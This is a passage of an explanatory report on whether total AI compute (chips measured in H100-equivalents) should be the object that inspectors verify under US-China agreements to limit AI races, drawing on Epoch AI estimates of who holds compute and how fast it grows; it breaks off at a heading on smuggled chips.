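# Total AI compute as the object to verify in agreements that limit AI races

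## What is a compute stock, and why would an agreement count it?

A compute stock is the total quantity of AI chips that a state or company holds at one moment. Researchers have proposed several agreements under which rival states, usually the United States and China, would limit their development of AI. Any such agreement has to name something that each side can check on the other, and the compute stock is one candidate. In nuclear arms control, the obvious precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could count from above.

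No agreement of this kind is in force, though the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, Trump objected that rules might slow innovation, and Xi wanted people to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit how much AI hardware either country may own.

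### From a chip to a data center

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these calculations at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American firm Nvidia leads the GPU market. Google designs a more specialized chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and the Chinese firm Huawei makes the Ascend series. Gaming cards do similar arithmetic, but this report follows Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in using "AI chips" only for high-end products meant for data centers.

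A chip needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Operators stack these servers in racks. A data center houses the racks, often with many thousands of chips, along with networking, power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues use the word "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, so a data center can hold several clusters, and a cluster can span several sites. Developers usually keep a cluster in one place because exchanging data over a distance slows the chips down.

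Developers use their chips mainly for research, training and running models (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). In training, a model learns from a very large body of data, which produces a set of numerical values called weights. Running the finished model, for a customer or for the company itself, is called inference. Researchers use chips to try out new methods in many smaller experiments before anyone commits to a large training run. An owner's compute allocation is how it divides its stock among these uses.

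Largely the same hardware does all three jobs, which complicates an agreement between rivals. A company that serves chatbots this month can use many of the same chips for training next month, perhaps with some loss of efficiency. A foreign government that sees its rival building a new data center can tell that the rival will have more capacity, but not what the capacity is for.

### Measuring a stock

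Chips differ widely in speed, so a bare count of them misleads. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out the method. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform (8-bit arithmetic is a low-precision kind that suits AI work), divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

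H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total for a mixed stock is the sum of the H100-equivalents for each type of chip. This unit is convenient, but it ignores differences in memory and in how fast chips pass data to one another, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally useful.

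Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-meter container, and that a facility with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts of electricity. The world total is many millions of H100-equivalents.

A stock changes through flows. Suppose a country has a stock of 1 million H100-equivalents and a flow of 100,000 new ones a month. If it loses no chips, it will hold 2.2 million after a year. Chips that wear out, go abroad or are destroyed are negative flows. A rival that starts with 500,000 but adds 150,000 a month would catch up in ten months, so opening stocks alone are not enough to predict which country will have more compute.

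H100-equivalents measure how many operations a compute stock can perform each second, whereas the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. Ten thousand chips running for ninety days perform as many operations as ninety thousand running for ten days, if both groups run equally well. A cap on the size of training runs therefore doesn't stop a country from accumulating chips, and a developer with a capped number of chips can still do a larger run by training for longer.

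Neither figure accounts for better software. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If someone finds a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles, but an inspector who counts chips sees no change.

The drafters of an agreement would also have to decide whose stock each chip counts toward. Epoch AI tracks who owns compute, and warns that the owner is not always the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. American firms also commonly build data centers abroad, and Chinese firms can rent capacity outside China. If an American company owns a data center in a third country and rents it to a Chinese developer, a treaty could count those chips toward any of the three countries' stocks.

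### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. A government that holds back on AI while its rival secretly continues may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can see what the rival is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on how well each can tell that the others comply. It concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology.

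Some checks need the consent of the state under scrutiny, such as visits by inspectors. Others do not. Arms controllers call these national technical means, and they include satellites and the interception of signals. Whatever the method, the inspectors or analysts must measure some particular thing, the verification object. An AI agreement could choose among at least five:

- chips: how many each party holds, of what types, and where;
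- data centers: the facilities themselves, with the electricity they draw and the cooling equipment they need;
- training runs: how many operations a developer spends on one model;
- model weights: which trained models exist, who has copies, and how the models score on safety tests;
- research: which new methods people are working on.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds others, including the data that developers train on and the industries in which a system operates.

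Proposals that pick the same object can still set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that would ban training runs above a stated size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Research is harder to limit with a number. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses, for example, having inspectors check a developer's training data for text written by another AI, in case the agreement restricts such data. It also notes that negotiators may struggle to define what counts as a forbidden improvement.

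Nearly all these schemes involve chips, even when their official object is something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes chips as the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and treats finding them as one of several verification goals. Finding them matters because an inspector has to know a chip exists before checking what it is doing. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that a party's declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centers. Hardware can be divided the same way into declared compute, which a party has reported under an agreement, and undeclared compute, which it has not.

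What an agreement should count depends on its purpose. If governments mainly fear that one model will help terrorists build a weapon, they will want to examine models, and they will learn little from the total number of chips in a country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, aims to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability too soon. It therefore limits the scale of training and prohibits certain research, and inspectors would track chips to enforce those limits. This report is about agreements to keep rival states from racing each other. Such an agreement should count whatever each government looks at to judge whether it is falling behind.

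### Races and the security dilemma

Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which no rival has a strong reason to strike first, or to race for fear of falling behind. It can fail even when nobody wants a conflict. A state that feels insecure builds up its arsenal as a precaution. Its rival can see the buildup but not the motive, so it does the same. Each buildup seems to confirm the other state's fears, and both states end up with larger arsenals and less safety than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

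Sastry and colleagues see the potential for a race in AI hardware. If a country invests heavily in compute and others cannot tell how it uses that compute, they argue, suspicion could push competitors to invest more as well. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to enlarge its own missile program. A reasonably accurate count of Soviet missiles would have relieved some of that pressure.

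The parallel with missiles supports counting chips, but only partly. A missile has one purpose, so the number of missiles was most of what Washington needed to know. Sastry and colleagues worry partly about how compute is used, which a count of chips doesn't show. They also note that more transparency can, in some cases, make a race worse. This could happen if a state that had assumed it was level learned that it was well behind.

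### Two claims about the total

The case for an agreement that counts the total stock of compute rests on two claims. The first is that, among all the things an agreement could count, total compute bears most directly on whether states feel driven to race. The second is that total compute is also the easiest of these things for an outsider to see. If both were true, the quantity negotiators most needed to limit would also be the one they could best check. Each claim has serious critics.

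*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) treats a country's total compute as the strategic quantity. American export rules are meant to keep the chips that China can buy a generation behind, but Phillips-Robins and Tan would prefer rules that keep America's total compute ahead. They are advising one side on how to stay in front rather than designing a truce, but a truce would have to deal with governments that think this way. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." CSIS argues that a country with a much smaller stock can keep pace if it gathers enough chips behind a single developer, much as a state can deter a nuclear attack without matching its enemy's arsenal.

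Chips are easier to observe than data and algorithms, which people can copy easily, because chips are physical objects and large-scale AI needs thousands of specialized ones in buildings that consume a great deal of power. In a 2023 essay that Sastry and colleagues quote, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that AI poses a different and harder problem for arms control than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons were tangible and therefore countable, they wrote, whereas the advances that matter in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Their objection to counting AI is a good one, but it is weaker for chips, which are also tangible. Small sites raise a more serious doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A state that spread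 its chips over enough small buildings could hold a large total that no one else had counted.

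## Why might total compute matter more than any one model?

Hidden chips are a worry only if total compute matters, and there are four arguments that it does, each partly right. A state can switch its chips from one task to another, so the total shows what it could do with AI, whatever it is using them for now. The total also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A stock of chips takes years to build, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours, and the model will probably lose its lead within months. Finally, rivals react to what they can see, which includes data centers.

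### Moving chips between uses

OpenAI has disclosed more about its compute than other leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024, then split it about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. A developer can evidently change its allocation within a year. This is weak evidence that anyone moved existing chips, because OpenAI's stock of chips quadrupled in 2025 and the company could have changed the split just by using new chips to serve customers. Rentals are better evidence that existing chips can be put to a different use. SpaceX trains its own models but also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a data center that one developer built can run a rival's models.

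The owner of a large stock of compute could use it to do a lot of training. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Some chips would be hard to redirect to one big project. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta use a lot of AI compute to choose advertisements and recommend content. Chips that do this work in scattered buildings may lack the fast links a big training run needs. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that China's domestically made chips had a high defect rate and were spread thinly across many developers. Both problems make large-scale training harder, though not impossible. A national total therefore overstates the largest training run a country could start next week, but it is a better guide to what the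 country could do after some months of rearranging its chips.

### How many copies can run at once

Scattered chips are less of a handicap for running models than for training them, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips. The number of copies follows from a simple division:

copies = chips in the stock ÷ chips per copy

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Moonshot stored an earlier model at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. At that precision, K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would be enough to hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text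 it is working on. If each copy gets 32 chips, 1 million H100s could run 1,000,000 ÷ 32 = 31,250 copies.

This figure is rough because H100-equivalents don't account for memory. One copy can also serve many users at once, so 31,250 copies could do the work of far more assistants than that.

The number of copies would matter most if the copies could do research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. In theory, they would do a million years of human research every year. At 32 chips per copy, they would need 320,000 chips, less than a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China's stock could run several such teams. Large powers could therefore each run a team of this size, and their total compute would determine how much larger one side's team could be than the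 other's.

The size of the larger team's advantage is uncertain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asks whether a nation with ten times its adversary's compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, but leaves the question open. Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as many discoveries, because they repeat one another's work and wait for the same results. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, so no owner could use all its chips to run copies of them.

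An owner with spare chips can also let each copy of a model think for longer. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can do many tasks with a lot of computation that they fail at with a little. In their military example, some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later, so a side that plans far enough ahead can set traps its opponent can't see. If two states ran identical weights, the one with more chips might still get better plans. This makes it harder to separate a model's power from the number of chips available to run it.

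### Replacing a model and replacing a stock

Copying the 1,400 gigabytes in the example above would take a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. A thief would first have to get past the developer's security, but many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Models are also replaced quickly, so a treaty that named particular models would soon be out of date. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and unveiled its successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

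Chips are much slower to replace. Chan identifies advanced chip manufacturing as China's main bottleneck in the near term. The United States and its partners have kept Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The factories instead use older machines and extra printing steps, so more of their chips fail and each working chip costs more. They hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

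All this applies to a country that can't simply buy chips. For those who can, stocks grow very fast. OpenAI's compute rose about seventeenfold in two years, so the chips it had in 2023 are now a small part of what it uses. The balance between the large holders changes slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest American data-center companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers) held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. An agreement that fixed a ratio between national stocks would therefore fix a quantity that moves by a few percentage points a year.

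### What rivals react to

A government that fears falling behind acts on its beliefs about its rival, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller develops this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If leaders think a rival is close to a decisive AI weapon, they may attack to prevent it, even if the weapon could never work. Large data centers can strengthen such beliefs because outsiders can see them being built.

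There is some evidence that Beijing reacts to compute. According to Chan, China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, made it a national priority. China was reacting to a threat to its own supply, not to the size of America's stock of compute. Chan also thinks Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through their economy than about building AI that matches humans in all areas. If he is right, America's total compute may frighten them less than the argument assumes.

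Visible growth in total compute may also be too gradual to set off a crisis. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could add compute a little at a time, so that no single moment would prompt China to intervene. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind. It has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a strong reason if they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage. A growing stock of chips looks more like the gradual case. It gives a rival a reason to build more of its own, while an unexpected jump in one model is more likely to give it a reason to strike.

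### If one system decides everything

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang are mostly worried about such a jump. In March 2025 they argued that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It could cancel out its rivals' nuclear weapons and do as it liked. They argued that rival great powers would sabotage the project before that happened.

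On this view, a rival should watch the project closest to superintelligence. A million chips used to recommend videos don't threaten anyone's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, so that nobody has a reason to attack the consumer services. An agreement that counted all chips equally would ignore the distinction they care about most.

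A limit on total compute would have to be very tight before it was sure to slow the leading project. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five developers it tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world then had roughly 16 million in operation and had bought about 20 million, according to Epoch AI. If the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the 20 million, they had around 14 million. An agreement could halve that and still leave enough for all five developers to carry on as before, provided that the owners cut only other uses.

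It is also misleading to treat a national stock of compute as the government's own. Private companies own most of the American chips. Epoch AI's figure for China likewise counts chips that went to Chinese companies, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as state ownership. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a country with a lot of scattered compute might get little use from it in a crisis if its adversary had tied a smaller amount more closely to its armed forces. They propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use the nation's computing for a national purpose and that capacity being ready, which could differ widely between two countries with equal stocks.

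Hendrycks and colleagues argue for watching one system, but their paper also gives reasons to count chips. They write that national power will depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them. The route to superintelligence they consider most likely is a team of 10,000 AI systems working as researchers, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit on the leading project alone would also be easy to evade if its owner could secretly move the work to another data center. A country's total compute puts a loose upper bound on what any project there could become.

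Others doubt that a single system would be decisive. Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, and that the size of the gap matters instead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for the first to reshape the world order. If they are right, two rivals with similar models would differ mainly in how much work they could get out of them, which depends on each rival's total compute.

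Vaynman and Volpe reject arms control for AI. They argue that civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking at code and data that no state would want to reveal. A limit on total compute would avoid this problem, because inspectors would not need to know what each chip was for. But it would also restrict hospitals and advertisers, not just armies.

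Delaney says that with less compute, China might not be competitive even with the same models. A state with few chips could steal a rival's weights, which would immediately give it an equally good model, at least until the rival's next one. Delaney lists such theft among the reasons why China might never fall far behind. A state could also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chan says that American developers have documented large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, but he thinks the method improves a model only up to a point and doesn't fully explain China's progress.

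How much total compute matters depends on the danger. If the danger is a weapon that one copy of a model could design in a week, a few dozen chips and a stolen model file are enough, and the national total is almost irrelevant. The total matters more if the danger is that a rival will automate its laboratories and factories years ahead of everyone else. A stolen file helps much less with that, because the thief lacks the chips to run it at that scale.

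### Compute shares against the capability gap

The United States and China offer a rough test of how much total compute matters because their stocks are so unequal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated at about 3 percent of the world total, with wide uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes capacity that Chinese users rent from Western cloud companies. Depending on the estimate, the five American hyperscalers alone had five to fourteen times as much compute as China.

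The gap between the best models is much smaller. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and judged it eight months behind.

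Other measurements suggest an even smaller gap. On tests that DeepSeek chose itself, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The best American and Chinese models differed by 2.7 percent in Stanford's AI Index, even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, with a score of 55, and Franzen noted that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there. By December it was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

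The choice of tests explains much of this spread. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public tests probably make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, since developers can prepare for them. The gap was also wide in hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a study by the British and American governments gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

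Eight months may also be a bigger gap than it sounds. CAISI combined its tests into a single scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about twelve. If the Chinese model solves a task half the time, the American one should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

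Even so, China has stayed within months of its rival with perhaps a tenth of the compute. This is evidence against a simple rule that the larger stock produces the better model. One reason is that a leading developer needs only part of a national stock. China's legal and smuggled chips together came to roughly as many as OpenAI alone used. Chan also credits more efficient methods, smuggling, rented compute overseas and distillation. This comparison supports the critics who say that a concentrated effort matters more than the national total.

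Changes over time would provide a stronger test than a single snapshot. The hyperscalers' share of compute rose during 2024 and 2025 while China's fell, so if total compute decided the quality of the best model, the gap in model quality should eventually widen. CAISI reports that it is widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects the agency of a political agenda and points to independent measurements in which the gap has stayed about the same. Neither result would be conclusive, because many months pass between ordering chips and training a model on them, and the recent divergence in compute may not have affected models yet.

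Distillation complicates the comparison further. If Chinese developers learn partly from the answers of American models, their results depend partly on American chips. China's record then wouldn't show what a country could achieve with a twentieth of the world's compute and no leader to copy. It also can't show how well China would have done with more chips. These tests also cover only models that outsiders can use, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released.

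The larger limitation is that a score for the best model measures its quality without counting how many copies are running, which is central to the argument from copies. Two countries could have equally good models while one ran ten times as many copies, and these tests would not show the difference. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Comparing that rate with economic growth or scientific output would test the argument much more directly than ranking models does.

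## How much AI compute exists, and who holds it?

By the end of 2025, companies around the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. American companies owned at least three quarters of that compute. Chinese companies had legally acquired a little over 5 percent, smuggled in some more, and rented a large but uncertain amount from cloud providers abroad. These figures are estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, a research organization that works from company accounts, building permits and satellite photographs. The estimates are much more reliable for the United States than for China.

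### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sells. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains, the group splits that revenue among chip models, going by what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by an estimated price:

units sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

In 2024 Epoch AI made an early, simple estimate of AI compute from Nvidia's sales and chip prices. It put Nvidia's AI chip sales since the start of 2022 at about $90 billion. It estimated that an A100, the H100's predecessor, cost $10,000 to $15,000 and an H100 cost $20,000 to $40,000, and arrived at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. The weak point is price, because the same revenue means half as many chips if an H100 cost $40,000 rather than $20,000.

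Nvidia has since given outsiders a way to test the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model's total was about 7 percent too low in H100-equivalents, which is very good for an outside estimate.

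The other big makers disclose less. Google gets its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers Google's purchases from Broadcom's remarks about its revenue. Epoch AI once based its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips on what it knew about Amazon's data centers. In March 2026, after Amazon published a figure, Epoch AI cut that estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales. In January 2026, it had raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36 percent but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent, because it now thought Google had switched to faster models sooner than it had assumed.

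Revisions of this size are consistent with the stated uncertainty. The high end of most 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the low end. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that wear out, but this makes little difference for now, since most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old.

### From chips to owners

Epoch AI then has to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has told investors several times that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. According to its *Methodology* for chip ownership, Epoch AI adjusts the analysts' shares until they agree with Nvidia's statements, then compares them with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts gave Meta about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in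 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13 percent.

Some owners' holdings are easier to estimate. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported having 250,000 of them at the end of 2024 and has since reported how much power its data centers can supply. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave held 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of only 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch calculated that the chips in service should have earned $4.93 billion in rent that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

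In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company and had attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. Although they call the unit "chips", the figures are in H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives the same 20.2 million in that unit, and Epoch AI's H100-equivalent figures for the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX add up to 15.7 million.

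| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

The number of chips can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. Between 2024 and 2025 Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The average Nvidia chip sold in 2026, however, is equivalent to nearly four H100s.

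Epoch AI estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and more than four times the Chinese figure. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, "everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and research laboratories. It probably also includes chips smuggled into China, because most of them seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian clouds.

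The seven American companies in the table owned 78 percent of the total. The full American share must be higher, since some of the unnamed owners are American, but it can't exceed about 94 percent.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) gave the United States a 75 percent share and China 15 percent, but it sorted known supercomputers by location. The newer figures sort chips by owner, so the difference between China's older 15 percent and newer 5 percent doesn't show that it lost two thirds of its share in a year. China's share has been falling, but Epoch AI bases that finding on its ownership data alone.

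### From permits and photographs to sites

Ownership records don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI looks for them separately, starting from news reports, company announcements and building permits. Its *Methodology* for data centers explains how it then uses satellite photographs to estimate a data center's power capacity. Photographs of a modern AI data center show rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the building can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so this gives an estimate of "IT power", the electricity available to the computers.

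One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference figure, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside.

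Estimating a building's compute from its power requires guessing which chips are inside. An H100 needs about 1.47 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and a Blackwell B200 needs about 2.08. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 68,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s, and the B200s would count as 120,000 H100-equivalents. The building could look the same in a photograph either way, so Epoch AI decides which chips to assume by looking up what the owner was buying at the time.

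Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the sites catalogued by Epoch AI held 15 percent of the world's AI compute. That share had risen to 26 percent at the end of March 2026 and 44 percent in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed 86 sites. On December 3 it reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. As far as anyone knows, most of the remaining compute isn't hidden. Epoch AI started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and has not yet listed many data centers below 100 megawatts.

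### How fast the stocks grow

The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, a figure for the end of 2025 is far out of date a year later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Those sales alone would more than double the world's stock that year, to over 43 million H100-equivalents, before counting chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

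The site data allow a rough check on the 43 million figure. Epoch AI now lists 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If each H100-equivalent takes about a kilowatt, these sites hold about 16 million. If that is 46 percent of what is running, the world has about 34 million in operation. The uncertainty in the coverage figure gives a range of 20 million to 52 million. The number in operation should be somewhat below 43 million because new chips take weeks or months to install.

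China's own production is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 530,000 the year before. That would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 percent allowing for the error ranges. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor. China makes little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts.

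Imports could increase China's total much faster than its factories can, quickly changing national shares that otherwise move slowly. The United States has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, although none had shipped by January 2026. If the United States exported three million H200s, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. Exports on that scale would also nearly quadruple the 1.12 million that Chinese companies held legally at the end of 2025.

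### Huawei's output

About 700,000 of China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents came from Huawei chips, and nearly all the rest came from Nvidia chips. Huawei doesn't publish its production, and analysts disagree about it. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, while the investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's production of all AI chips at 200,000, though Epoch AI suspects that this figure covers only chips made without foreign parts.

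The mix of chip models matters as much as the number of chips. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 chips and Bernstein 700,000, but Bernstein expected half of its total to be the older 910B, which has less than half the computing power of a 910C. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the two forecasts come to about 560,000 and 390,000 H100-equivalents, so a gap of 15 percent in chips becomes one of more than 40 percent in compute. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed, and gives a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Bernstein's figure falls below that range, so the range may be too narrow.

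Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, account for about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's ownership figures for 2025 leave them out because the makers it omits add up to less than 10 percent of the world's compute. This is reasonable for estimating the world total, but it leaves out nearly a fifth of China's compute.

### Smuggled chips

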